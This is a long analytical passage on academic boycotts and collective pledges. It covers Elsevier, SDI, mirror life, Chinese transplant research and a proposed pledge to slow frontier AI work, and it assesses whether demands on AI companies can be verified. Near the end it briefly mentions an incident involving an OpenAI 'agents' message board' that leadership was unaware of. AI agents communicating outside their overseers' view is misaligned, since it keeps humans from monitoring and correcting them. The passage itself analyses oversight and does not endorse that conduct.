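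PACBI also replies that the critics worry about the wrong people's freedom. Israel closed all Palestinian universities during the uprising that began in 1987, some for years, and military rule has restricted Palestinian academics' movement. Two early supporters of the boycott, Omar Barghouti and Lisa Taraki, accepted that it might temporarily restrict some people's freedom for the sake of wider freedom. The AAUP answered in 2006 that they were assuming that some freedoms rank above others and that a boycott was the best way to secure them.

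Whether a boycott is justified therefore depends largely on whether it works. Cancelling a lecture might be acceptable if it would help to reopen a closed university. But if the boycott has no such effect, the people who lose their contacts suffer for nothing, unless refusing complicity is valuable in itself.

### Did greater harm bring greater influence?

The dispute over KAIST did almost no harm to research, and the university gave the requested promise within a day. The most damaging break came after the First World War. It was a punishment, and it does not seem to have offered German scientists any way to end it. Russia kept fighting long after Western laboratories had cut their ties. The boycott of South Africa seriously hindered few academics, and its influence on the government was also doubtful.

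These comparisons don't prove that harm is useless, because the most damaging breaks came with wars, when governments had the strongest reasons not to give in. But in the bargaining model, a loss matters only if the people making the decision feel it. A president or prime minister loses very little when a physicist loses a co-author, whereas a few days of bad publicity immediately hurt KAIST's president.

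The losses have alarmed Israeli university leaders, who have mostly responded by fighting the boycott. VERA told the Israeli parliament in September 2025 that it had spent $800,000 on legal work over two years. Investigate Europe reports that VERA's lawyers have taken up boycotts with 27 universities in nine European countries, and that the Council for Higher Education is opening an office to combat boycotts, funded with 6 million shekels (about €1.7 million) of state money for 2026. The BDS movement's list of milestones consists of universities, unions and associations that joined the boycott, and includes no concession by an Israeli university.

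Israeli universities most fear losing access to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. A vice-president of Ben-Gurion University called membership "a matter of life and death" for Israeli academia. Researchers could not impose this loss on their own, because only the EU can end Israel's membership. The Commission proposed a partial suspension in July 2025, but too few member states supported it. Negotiations over the next programme are due in 2027. Boycotts might affect them by keeping European politicians' attention on the issue, much as the Soviet campaign worked partly through the US Congress.

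Some Israeli academics blame their own government. Itai Ater, an economist at Tel Aviv University who belongs to a protest group of academics, said the government's actions over four years had damaged the country's image and helped cause the collapse in European grants. VERA's 2026 report also lists government policies among the reasons for Europe's hostility, including proposals for a death penalty for terrorists and ministers' statements supporting violence against Palestinians. It asks for help in stopping the decline in European attitudes towards Israel, but does not ask the government to change those policies.

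## Do researchers keep such pledges, and do others take their place?

Many researchers break a boycott pledge when it gets in the way of their careers, and others usually take the boycotters' place if the work needs only common skills. In one sample of scientists who had pledged not to publish with Elsevier, about 38% of those who went on publishing did so with Elsevier at least once. Thousands of American academics refused missile-defence money in the 1980s, but the programme had plenty of other applicants. Biologists have so far had more success in stopping work on mirror life, which very few people had been pursuing.

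### Why it can pay to let others boycott

If a boycott stops a dangerous project, everyone is safer, including researchers who kept working with the target. Each researcher is therefore tempted to free-ride and leave the boycotting to others. If enough of them do, the boycott will fail even though the whole group wants it to succeed.

Suppose a boycott succeeds if at least k researchers take part (k meant something else in the bargaining model above). Success is worth b to each researcher in the group, whether or not they took part, and taking part lowers a researcher's payoff by c.

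Someone who signs an ordinary pledge pays c whatever the others do. The signature changes the result only if exactly k − 1 others sign, since with fewer the boycott fails anyway, and with more it succeeds anyway. So signing pays only if

P(exactly k − 1 others sign) × b > c.

Suppose a boycott needs six of ten researchers to succeed, and each researcher gains b = 3 if it succeeds but loses c = 1 by signing. Everyone would be better off if all ten signed. But if each of the other nine has a 50% chance of signing, the chance that exactly five do, so that one more signature decides the outcome, is about 0.25. Signing then brings an expected gain of 0.74 and a loss of 1, so a researcher who cares only about the outcome doesn't sign.

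A threshold pledge binds only if enough people make it. If the threshold is also k, signing costs nothing when too few others sign. When exactly k − 1 others sign, the signature sets off the boycott and the signer gains b − c. When k or more others sign, the boycott would have succeeded anyway and the signer pays c for nothing. Signing therefore pays if

P(exactly k − 1) × (b − c) > P(k or more) × c.

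In the example, the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 0.25, so the same researcher now signs.

The condition is easier to compare with the first one after some rearranging:

P(exactly k − 1) × b > P(k − 1 or more) × c.

The benefit is the same as before, but the sacrifice now counts only if the boycott happens. A threshold therefore removes the risk of making sacrifices for a failed boycott, but not the temptation to leave a successful one to others, as the table shows for the same group of ten. Each figure is a researcher's expected net gain from signing.

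| Chance that each of the others signs | Ordinary pledge, six needed | Threshold pledge, six needed | Threshold pledge, all ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.78 | +0.12 | just above 0 |
| 50% | −0.26 | +0.24 | +0.004 |
| 80% | −0.80 | −0.78 | +0.27 |

When the others are very likely to sign, the threshold pledge is almost as unattractive as the ordinary one, because the boycott will probably succeed without any one person. Free-riding disappears only if success requires every member of the group. Then k or more others can never sign, so the right side of the condition is zero, and signing is worthwhile whenever b is greater than c and there is some chance that everyone else will sign. But this gives each member a veto. Even if each of the ten independently has an 80% chance of signing, all ten sign only 11% of the time.

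Large groups weaken the incentive to sign, because one signature is so unlikely to be decisive. If 501 of a field's 1,000 researchers must take part and each has a 50% chance of signing, an ordinary pledge is worth signing only for someone who values success about 40 times as much as what they would give up. If the pledge takes effect only once 501 have signed, this falls to about 20 times. Most people who sign large pledges therefore probably have some other reason, such as not wanting to be complicit, which makes refusing less of a sacrifice.

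### How well did Elsevier's boycotters keep their word?

In the model, everyone who signs keeps their pledge. The 2012 boycott of Elsevier, one of the largest publishers of scientific journals, is a good test of this assumption because anyone can look up where a scientist has published.

The boycott of Elsevier began after the mathematician Timothy Gowers criticised the company in a blog post in January 2012. Signatories could promise not to publish in its journals, not to referee for them or not to do editorial work for them. They objected to high subscription prices, the sale of journals in large bundles full of unwanted titles, and Elsevier's attempts to restrict the free exchange of information, including its support for the Research Works Act, a US bill intended to limit open access to research.

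The campaign spread quickly beyond mathematics. Baez (2012), in *The Cost of Knowledge*, counted 4,760 signatories on 9 February, only 20% of them mathematicians. Epstein (2012), in *“Academic spring” sees widening boycott of Elsevier*, reported that by 27 February there were about 7,380 signatories and Elsevier had withdrawn its support for the bill. The withdrawal came only about five weeks after Gowers's post, too soon for many journals to have run short of papers, so the bad publicity probably mattered more than the lost work. Dropping the bill was also the easiest demand to meet, since Elsevier could do it without changing its prices or bundles.

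Nearly 16,000 people eventually signed the Elsevier boycott, and more than 80% of them promised not to publish with the company. In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) looked up what about 500 signatories in chemistry and about 500 in psychology had published since making that promise. They could not identify 21% of them and found no publications for another 19%. A further 37% had published only with other publishers, and 23% had published with Elsevier. Among the signatories they could identify who had published anything, 38% had published with Elsevier.

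Some of these people had a reasonable excuse. A scientist with many co-authors may have no say in where a paper goes, and a few signatories said so when they signed. The signatory was not the first, last or sole author in 65% of the chemistry cases and 46% of the psychology cases. Others may not have realised that Elsevier owned a journal such as *Cell*, or may have thought that an open-access article didn't count. But the check missed some broken promises. It covered at most four years and only papers that journals had accepted, and when the dates were unclear, Heyman and colleagues assumed that the author had submitted the paper before signing.

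They did not compare signatories with similar scientists who hadn't signed, so it is hard to say how much the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. Suppose a fifth of the papers in a field appear in Elsevier journals and a typical scientist publishes five papers in four years. About 67% of scientists who ignored the boycott would then publish with Elsevier at least once. If the true figure were close to that, the 38% among signatories would suggest that many of them changed where they published, unless they had already been avoiding Elsevier.

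In the samples, 29% of chemists and 17% of psychologists broke their promise to avoid Elsevier. Avoiding it may have been harder in chemistry, but chemists may also just have published more papers or had more co-authors who could overrule them.

Heyman and colleagues describe the boycott as a social dilemma. A scientist may reason that publishing in a prestigious Elsevier journal is good for their career, while everyone else's refusal will force the company to change. This is the free-rider's reasoning from the model, but it applies after signing as well as before. Heyman and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 signatories across all fields were clearly keeping their promise by publishing elsewhere, which they call "a drop in the ocean". Elsevier didn't need to replace each of them, because so many other scientists were already sending it papers.

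The boycott had some lasting effects. Several editors resigned from Elsevier journals, and the whole editorial board of one, *Lingua*, left to start an open-access competitor, *Glossa*. An editorial board can do this without waiting for thousands of authors to join.

In 2015 the association of Dutch universities asked editors to resign from Elsevier journals, and soon reached an agreement with the company to gradually make Dutch scientists' articles open access. Critics thought the agreement was weak. Still, Heyman and colleagues conclude that boycotts like this one may need the support of universities or funding bodies to have a real impact. An association can also make one decision for all of a country's universities, which leaves less room for free-riding.

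### Who took the money that physicists refused?

Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles in 1983. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Many physicists thought that a reliable shield was impossible and that trying to build one would speed up the nuclear arms race.

In 1985 two young physicists at Cornell University, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, and two at the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, started petitions that later became a single national pledge. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reproduces the text, in which signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The pledge named no condition for ending the refusal, so it was not strictly a conditional boycott, but the signatories hoped to persuade Congress to stop supporting the programme.

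The boycotters wanted to deprive SDI of prestige as well as labour. James Ionson, the official in charge of its university research, had reportedly told researchers that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and persuade Congress to be more generous. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* recounts that MIT's president, Paul Gray, publicly objected to this use of universities.

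The pledge drew wide support in physics departments. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, Physics Today reported. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That October, the organisers said that nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 leading physics departments had signed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's ‘star wars’*.

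Researchers who signed might lose military grants, even ones that had nothing to do with SDI. Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics quoted in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985), said of military research, "That's where the money is these days." Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that he was not keen on funding people who publicly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research.

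Other academics wanted the money, however. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ stirs debate at colleges* reported in August 1985 that academic scientists had already sent the SDI office close to 2,000 project applications. Some were enthusiastic about the research, and others were short of funds and saw no alternative. Dwight Duston, an official in Ionson's office, said that opposition at two or three universities did not much bother the programme's staff, though he had an obvious reason to play it down. The applications came in before most of the signatures, so they don't measure how many people replaced boycotters, but they do show that SDI had many applicants to choose from.

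Even at Cornell, some researchers were willing to do SDI work. The head of its electrical engineering department estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, especially those working on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. One Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. According to Charles in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Shealy saw the programme as a way to pay for this research, not as a project to shoot down missiles.

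The pledge was probably most popular among researchers who had the least to lose by signing it. A theoretical physicist who would never have applied for SDI money gave up nothing by promising not to, and SDI lost nothing either. At Illinois, the petition was less successful among engineers, who may have had more to lose.

Pledging was harder for staff at government and industrial laboratories, where much of the work took place. They usually had little control over their funding sources, so for some a pledge would have meant promising to resign. More than 2,000 current and former laboratory scientists instead signed a letter asking Congress to limit the programme, without refusing to work on it.

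Many physicists opposed deploying SDI but supported research on it. A polling firm interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of the programme. They opposed deployment by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research by 77% to 21%. Physicists who held both views could therefore accept a research grant with a clear conscience.

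SDI's budget kept growing. Hale (1987), testifying for the Congressional Budget Office, put the Defense Department's spending on it at $1.4 billion in 1985, $2.7 billion in 1986 and $3.2 billion in 1987. Kogut had hoped to slow this growth to give Congress time to reconsider, and it did slow, from 85% after inflation in 1986 to 17% in 1987. Congress provided only two-thirds of the $4.8 billion that the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI* (1986) defended for 1987. The scientists' objections may have given some members of Congress a reason to spend less. But there is no direct evidence that the pledge slowed the growth, and a shortage of willing researchers clearly wasn't holding the programme back.

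The campaign had a more visible effect on universities. After it began at Cornell, the university required researchers applying for SDI money to state in writing that Cornell did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name for publicity (reported in Physics Today, July 1985). The requirement addressed part of the signatories' complaint about prestige but did not stop anyone from taking the money.

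Nobody seems to have checked how many signatories kept this pledge, as Heyman and colleagues did for the Elsevier boycott. It may have been easier to keep than the Elsevier pledge, because physicists decide for themselves whether to apply for a grant, while a co-author may choose the journal for a joint paper.

### Why mirror life has been different so far

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things almost always use only one of the two. Mirror bacteria would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

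In December 2024 an international group of scientists called for a moratorium on work that could create mirror life. Some of them had been working towards it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had taken preliminary steps towards a mirror cell before conversations with biosecurity experts raised serious concerns, according to a USA Today report excerpted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The moratorium applied to the scientists' own work, so it was not a boycott, but it also raises the question of whether others would take their place.

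So far nobody is known to have taken their place. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped and no scientist still had it as a long-term goal. However, they could easily miss a secret project.

The researchers who renounced mirror life had several advantages over the physicists. Few people were trying to make it, so the renunciation was close to the case in the model where everybody's participation counts. The goal they gave up was distant. Some scientists thought it would take more than ten years and a great deal of money to reach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. They also didn't have to abandon the useful part of the field, since they supported continued research on mirror proteins as possible drugs. And the danger would threaten the researchers as well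 as everyone else, which makes b large.

As the technology improves, more people will be able to work on mirror life, and the renunciation will depend on them too. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus. Researchers who study ordinary synthetic cells could also produce a blueprint for a mirror cell, though they have no interest in making one.

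Scientists disagree about how much of this earlier work to restrict. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, says mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature, according to MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). Scientists can hold this view and still renounce mirror bacteria, but it means they agree least about the research that would make it possible for others to replace those who abstain.

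Formal rules have been slow to follow. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's national research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. For now, the renunciation depends mainly on the scientists concerned agreeing to it.

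### A threshold pledge for AI researchers

The mirror-life moratorium partly inspired a proposal for AI researchers, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, which appeared online in May 2026. Its author suspects that many researchers at frontier AI companies keep doing work that worries them because they feel powerless to change anything alone. Under the proposal, each researcher would promise to stop work on making AI models more capable for K months, but only if at least N employees at each frontier company made the same promise. During those months, they could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but do only safety research. The proposal doesn't set N or K. It would begin with a survey to find out which version, if any, researchers would sign.

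The proposed pledge requires signatures at each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. This addresses a second free-rider problem, between the companies, because no researcher would have to stop while a competitor's staff carried on as before. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes much the same dilemma.

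But the requirement also lets one reluctant workforce block the whole plan. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only 21% of the time. A low N would be easier to reach, but it might trigger a stoppage too small to slow anything. The formula for a threshold pledge assumes that the number of signers that triggers the boycott is also enough for it to succeed. If it isn't, signers again risk making sacrifices for a boycott that fails.

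A website would keep signatories' names secret until every company reached the trigger, but would publish the number of signatures at each company, identifying the companies only by letter. Secrecy makes it safer to sign early, and the public counts would warn signatories when they might soon have to stop work. The counts could also encourage people to wait. Someone who sees 27 signatures at a company that needs 100 has little reason to take even a small risk that day, and someone who sees 150 knows that the company doesn't need another.

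The organisers must confirm that each signatory works at a frontier company, or outsiders could inflate the counts, but the author has no real solution for this. The obvious method is to message a work email address, but the employer may be able to see the message, and the author doubts that any method is free of risk. Signatories would also need a way to withdraw, particularly if they changed jobs. The preliminary survey has a similar problem and would probably need approval from a research ethics board, which would require a university or other institution willing to act as a partner.

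Foreign researchers in the United States could lose their right to stay as well as their jobs. Someone on an H-1B work visa who is dismissed has 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the country were educated abroad, mostly in China and India, although some will have citizenship or permanent residence. In the model's terms, c varies enormously even between colleagues in the same workplace, so a single threshold suits only some of them.

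Researchers in China may face closer government scrutiny and penalties beyond dismissal, and they have fewer examples of this kind of collective action to follow. If the pledge requires signatures from researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek, the people least free to sign can keep it from taking effect for everyone else. If it leaves those companies out, researchers elsewhere may refuse to sign because Chinese companies could catch up during the stoppage. The author doesn't claim to know whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile, and asks readers for their view.

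Replacement is a problem even if enough people sign. A commenter on the proposal argued that progress may come to depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers but agreed that time to have a major impact might be running out. Anthropic's figures support this worry. By August, its AI systems were doing about a quarter of the company's research and development work on their own. A company could therefore replace some of the strikers with AI, which the SDI office could not do.

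The proposal has no way to enforce the promise either. Once the trigger was reached, the site would publish the names, so colleagues could notice who was still at work. It would be much harder to check a promise to do only safety research, because the same experiment can serve both safety research and the work the signatory had promised to stop. And if many more people had signed than the stoppage needed, each could reason, like some of Elsevier's authors, that one person's return would make no difference.

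The author thinks the effort could be useful even if the stoppage never happened. A large count would show that many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice. The author suggests that a small count would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself, by showing that researchers are reluctant to act. This argument is weak, because a small count could equally mean that researchers feared for their visas, distrusted the website or were not very worried about their work.

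The author could not organise the pledge and invited others to do so. There is no sign that anyone has launched it.

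## How can outsiders tell whether a demand has been met?

Outsiders can usually tell if the demand was for a visible act, such as a prisoner's release. They have much more trouble if the demand was for an institution to stop something it does in private. Medical journals and societies had this problem when they refused Chinese transplant research that used organs from executed prisoners. A senior Chinese official promised that the practice would end on 1 January 2015, but no independent body seems to have confirmed that it did. Most demands that researchers could put to an AI company would be similarly hard to check, although an outside auditor who publishes findings would help a lot.

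### Four tests of a demand

Four questions help to separate demands that outsiders can verify from those they have to take on trust:

1. Does the demand name an act that people can observe?
2. Can someone independent of the target inspect the evidence?
3. Would it be costly to fake compliance?
4. Would outsiders notice if the target later went back on its concession?

The release of Orlov and Shcharansky passed all four tests because both men appeared in public abroad, where reporters could question them and the Soviet police could not quietly take them back. KAIST's assurance about "meaningful human control" failed all of them. The phrase specified no particular act, outsiders had no right to inspect the software, the words took no effort to repeat, and engineers could later have removed the human operator without outsiders knowing.

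A verifiable demand also helps a target that intends to comply. If boycotters can't tell a real concession from an empty one, they may continue the boycott either way. In the bargaining model, this lowers r, the chance that conceding ends the boycott, so the target has less reason to concede.

### A boycott that asked for proof

For decades, China's hospitals relied on executed prisoners for organs. *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data* (Robertson, Hinde and Lavee, 2019) cites an estimate of around 120,000 transplants between 1977 and 2009, of which Chinese officials described only 130 as voluntary. Many doctors abroad considered the practice indefensible even when a prisoner had signed a consent form, because someone awaiting execution cannot freely refuse.

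In *Time for a boycott of Chinese science and medicine*, published in The Lancet on 1 October 2011, five doctors and ethicists (Caplan, Danovitch and colleagues, 2011) called on conferences and journals to turn down Chinese transplant papers, and on researchers to stop cooperating on transplant studies. The refusals would apply "unless it can be verified that the organ source is not an executed prisoner", as quoted in Globalnyt's *Organtransplantationer fra henrettede fanger udfordrer menneskerettigheder*.

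This condition applied to each piece of research separately. A Chinese surgeon who could document where the organs came from could still publish, whatever the government did, whereas a South African professor under a total boycott had no such option. But a journal editor in London or New York had to decide whether a hospital's paperwork was genuine.

The Transplantation Society, an international body for transplant professionals, had an earlier and milder policy. According to *The Transplantation Society's Policy on Interactions With China*, doctors involved in transplanting prisoners' organs could not become members, and the society would not accept meeting presentations that used data from recipients of those organs. Chinese doctors could still attend the meetings because the society wanted to encourage dialogue.

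The Journal of Clinical Investigation also adopted a rule. Its editors, Rockman and Turka, and Caplan, the ethicist who had led the Lancet call, announced that it would consider no manuscript on human organ transplantation unless the donor's uncoerced consent was "provided and substantiated". In their fuller explanation, they asked only for a signed statement that the organs had not come from executed prisoners, which is easy to fake unless somebody checks it. The editors hoped to draw attention to the use of prisoners' organs, but did not expect journals to end it on their own. They said they did not want to punish the many Chinese doctors who found the practice abhorrent.

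### What the journals checked

Very few journals seem to have asked for proof. *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources and ethics review*, by the bioethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues (BMJ Open, 2019), reviewed 445 studies of transplants in China, published between 2000 and April 2017 and covering 85,477 transplants. Of these studies, 412 (92.5%) did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 439 (99%) did not report that the donors had consented.

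Yet 324 papers (73%) reported approval from an ethics committee. A committee can approve research on organ recipients without asking about the donors, so the journals' routine check missed the disputed act. Some assurances were also hard to believe. Nineteen papers stated that no organs came from prisoners, although they covered 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

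The audit measured what authors reported, and a missing statement doesn't prove that a particular organ came from a prisoner. Some of the papers appeared before anyone had called for a boycott. But the 2011 condition put the burden of proof on the authors, and by that standard almost none of the papers published after October 2011 should have been accepted.

Rogers and colleagues called on journals to retract the papers while investigating them, and some did. *Retraction* (2019), a notice in PLOS ONE that July, concerns a study of cancers after liver transplants. The researchers had told the journal that all the organs came from volunteers but supplied no consent forms. A month later the journal retracted a study of survival after liver transplants for similar reasons. *Retraction* (2019), the second notice, records that the researchers had denied using executed prisoners' organs and claimed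 to have written consent from every donor or family. They too supplied no documents when the journal asked.

Retractions were still appearing in 2026. *RETRACTION*, a notice from August of that year, concerns patients who had liver transplants between 2002 and 2007. The authors never answered the publisher's questions about the donors, and the editors had also found duplicated data in the graphs.

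The rule is workable because a journal can retract a paper without proving anything about a prisoner. It only has to establish that the authors can't support their statement. But a surgeon whose paper is retracted more than ten years after the operations has already had most of the professional benefit from it.

### How the official answer changed

In 2001 a Chinese surgeon who had defected told the US Congress about removing skin from executed prisoners. China's foreign ministry called the testimony "sensational lies" and said that organs came mainly from voluntary donors. Officials first admitted in late 2005 that hospitals used executed prisoners' organs.

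Robertson and colleagues describe two later promises to stop. In November 2013, the leaders of China's 38 largest transplant centres promised in writing to do so at a conference in Hangzhou, but the practice continued. In March 2014, the leaders of The Transplantation Society and an allied group told President Xi Jinping in an open letter that the world scorned China for it. In December 2014, Huang Jiefu, a former vice minister of health who had designed the country's transplant reforms, announced that hospitals would use only voluntary donors from 1 January 2015.

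Within weeks, Huang told Chinese media that death-row prisoners were citizens too and that those who wished to atone by donating organs should be encouraged, though they would have to go through the ordinary donation system. *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* credits two German journalists with noticing this "open back door" in the new rule. If a hospital can register a prisoner as a voluntary citizen donor, it can keep the promise on paper while still using prisoners' organs. Huang told The New York Times in November 2015 that his remarks had been only philosophical and that prisoners could not in practice enter the civilian system.

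Many foreign doctors accepted this. The Transplantation Society invited Huang to lecture at its 2016 congress. According to Chinese media, the society, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two other bodies told Huang in a joint letter in July 2017 that China's system was "ethically proper". The China Medical Board, an American foundation, has given nearly $2 million towards the reforms since 2006, partly to build a national computer system for allocating organs.

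The supporters had a reasonable strategy. Jeremy Chapman, a past president of The Transplantation Society, argued in *China and the organ trade* in 2013 that foreigners should help the Chinese doctors who were developing ethical programmes, while continuing to publicly oppose the use of prisoners' organs. Reformers would have struggled to replace those organs without a donation system, which foreign expertise could help them build. But certifying that reformers have succeeded is a different job from helping them. Robertson and colleagues object that the foreign bodies relied on pre-arranged visits to a few transplant centres and did not try to verify what officials told them.

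### Did officials invent the donation figures?

According to China's official figures, the number of voluntary deceased organ donors rose from 34 in 2010 to 6,316 in 2018. If accurate, these figures would be good evidence that hospitals had found another source of organs.

None of the official registries was open to the public, so Robertson and colleagues took annual totals from a Beijing newspaper and from slides that Chinese officials showed at meetings in the Vatican and Madrid. The Red Cross Society of China posted running totals online but kept no public history of them, so the researchers saved its web pages after each update from April 2014 to October 2017.

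The researchers found that the annual totals followed a quadratic curve almost exactly. A general quadratic has the form at² + bt + c, where t is the year and a, b and c are adjustable numbers. With so few annual totals, a close fit might be luck. But in July 2018, after the researchers had submitted a first version of their paper in April, the head of the computer system announced a total of 5,146 donors for 2017. With this figure included, an even simpler quadratic, with only one adjustable number, described the data. Real donations depend on accidents, strokes and the decisions of grieving families across a huge country, so one would expect them to be much less regular. Since growth can be smooth in any country, the researchers also compared China's figures with those of 50 others.

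The Red Cross totals followed a similar pattern, though less closely, and data from five provinces contained contradictions and implausible numbers. Robertson and colleagues concluded that only systematic falsification could plausibly explain all this. They also found that officials had classed some apparently involuntary donors as voluntary, and that other donations were genuine but often encouraged by large cash payments.

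This is strong evidence that outsiders cannot rely on the figures, but weaker evidence about how many organs came from death row prisoners. Provincial officials might, for example, have adjusted their numbers to meet central quotas. Jacob Lavee, one of the three researchers, had signed the 2011 call for a boycott, but readers don't have to trust the researchers' motives because anyone can re-analyse the published numbers they used.

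Chinese officials still deny the gravest allegation, that hospitals have killed detained Falun Gong practitioners, Uyghurs and other prisoners of conscience for their organs. Some Chinese researchers praise the new system. *The general public new views on deceased organ donation in China*, a 2020 review, credits the reforms with ensuring "fairness, impartiality, and transparency", but it studied public attitudes to donation and did not audit where organs came from.

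### From single papers to a whole country

In April 2022 the board of the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) went much further than the Lancet call. The society barred all transplant research involving organs or tissue from human donors in China from its meetings, its journals and its registry of heart and lung transplants (Holm, Fedson and colleagues, 2022, *International society for heart and lung transplantation statement on transplant ethics*). It also told members to avoid training visiting doctors without a guarantee that the doctors would not use the skills on prisoners' organs.

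A Chinese surgeon with impeccable records could no longer get an exemption. This follows from the evidence of falsification, since a consent form proves little if officials class involuntary donors as voluntary. But refusing exemptions also harmed surgeons who worked only with genuine volunteers, and Robertson and colleagues accept that some donors were volunteers.

The society promised to review the policy every year, pending "independently obtained proof that these practices have ceased". Another set of official statistics or a guided tour would not have counted as independent. But the society did not specify who should gather the proof, which hospitals they would need to enter or how much evidence would be enough. To prove that the practices had stopped everywhere in a country as large as China, inspectors would have needed access to prisons and courts as well as hospitals. Chinese officials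 could reasonably have concluded that nothing they were willing to offer would satisfy the society.

Other societies did not adopt similar policies. According to Sharif, Stone and Hughes (*ISHLT, transplant ethics and forced organ harvesting*), the policy set ISHLT apart from other professional transplant societies. Cook (*Doctors Linked to Unethical Organ Procurements Remain Active Across China*, 2026) identifies ISHLT as the only international body to have restricted papers by Chinese surgeons since 2022. A surgeon whom ISHLT turned away could therefore present the same work elsewhere.

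Cook also followed up a study of 71 Chinese papers, published between 1980 and 2015, that described removing hearts or lungs from donors whom doctors had not properly declared brain dead. More than 100 of the papers' authors were still practising, and 39 of them were named on more than one such paper. One of them, a leading heart surgeon, belongs to an American surgical association and hosted an international congress in Wuhan in 2024. Cook wrote the underlying report for a campaign group and acknowledges that some co-authors may not have taken part in the operations. The findings concern impunity for past conduct and can't show whether the practice continues.

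ISHLT was still refusing Chinese donor data for its 2025 annual meeting. In July 2026 it replaced that policy with a new ethics statement and a framework for applying it, starting with abstracts submitted from 3 August 2026 and extending to the society's journals (ISHLT, 2026). Under the framework, reviewers decide whether they have "sufficient confidence" that a particular submission meets the society's principles. According to ISHLT (2026), the framework is not meant to certify any country or institution.

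Neither announcement mentions China, so it is unclear whether the blanket refusal has ended. Their emphasis on individual submissions suggests a return to something like the 2011 approach. If so, the society has dropped its condition without announcing the independent proof it had asked for.

Foreign pressure probably influenced China. Robertson and colleagues call negative international attention a key reason for the reforms. But the first pilot programme began in 2010, before the Lancet call, so the boycott can't have prompted it. Various kinds of pressure helped bring about a new donation system and several promises, but not the access that outsiders would have needed to check them.

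### Five demands on an AI company

The table applies the four tests to five of the many demands researchers could make of an AI company. The entries are judgements about how each demand would probably work.

| Demand | Can outsiders see the act? | Who could inspect it? | Is it costly to fake? | Would they notice a reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a named project | Partly, through announcements and staff moves | An auditor with access to staff and budgets | No, if the work can continue under another name | Probably not |
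| Admit an outside auditor who publishes | Yes | Anyone can read the reports and ask about the auditor's access | Fairly, since the auditor's reputation is also at risk | Yes, because reports would stop |
| Report incidents | They see the reports but not the omissions | Auditors, regulators and victims | Only if outsiders are likely to learn of the incident | Not easily, since silence may mean that nothing happened |
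| Restrict automated AI research | No | An auditor with access to code and computing records | No, because staff can relabel the work | Not without continuous access |
| Stay below a capability limit | For released models, if everyone accepts the measure | Outside testers | It depends on the measure | For released models, but not for those used internally |

Even a demand to close a project, which looks like the most concrete kind, can be met in name only. A company could announce the closure, move the engineers to another team and continue the work. KAIST could have done the same with its object-tracking software if the signatories had demanded that it close the centre.

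Incident reports also depend on what a company knows about its own incidents. At OpenAI, for example, one team had discovered the agents' message board, but the leaders handling a related incident had not heard about it. An honest company can therefore file an incomplete report. Incidents that harm another company are easier to verify, because the victim can report them too.

A restriction on automated AI research is harder still to check. Anthropic's figures for how much research its AI systems do on their own come from the company itself. To enforce a limit of, say, 20%, an outsider would have to decide what counts as a piece of research and how much human supervision makes it human work. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether the company had complied.

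The demand for an auditor is the only one in the table that does well on all four tests. An auditor could also make the other four demands easier to verify.

### Auditors whom the companies choose

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have already promised to hire auditors. The accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026 also covers internal controls and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

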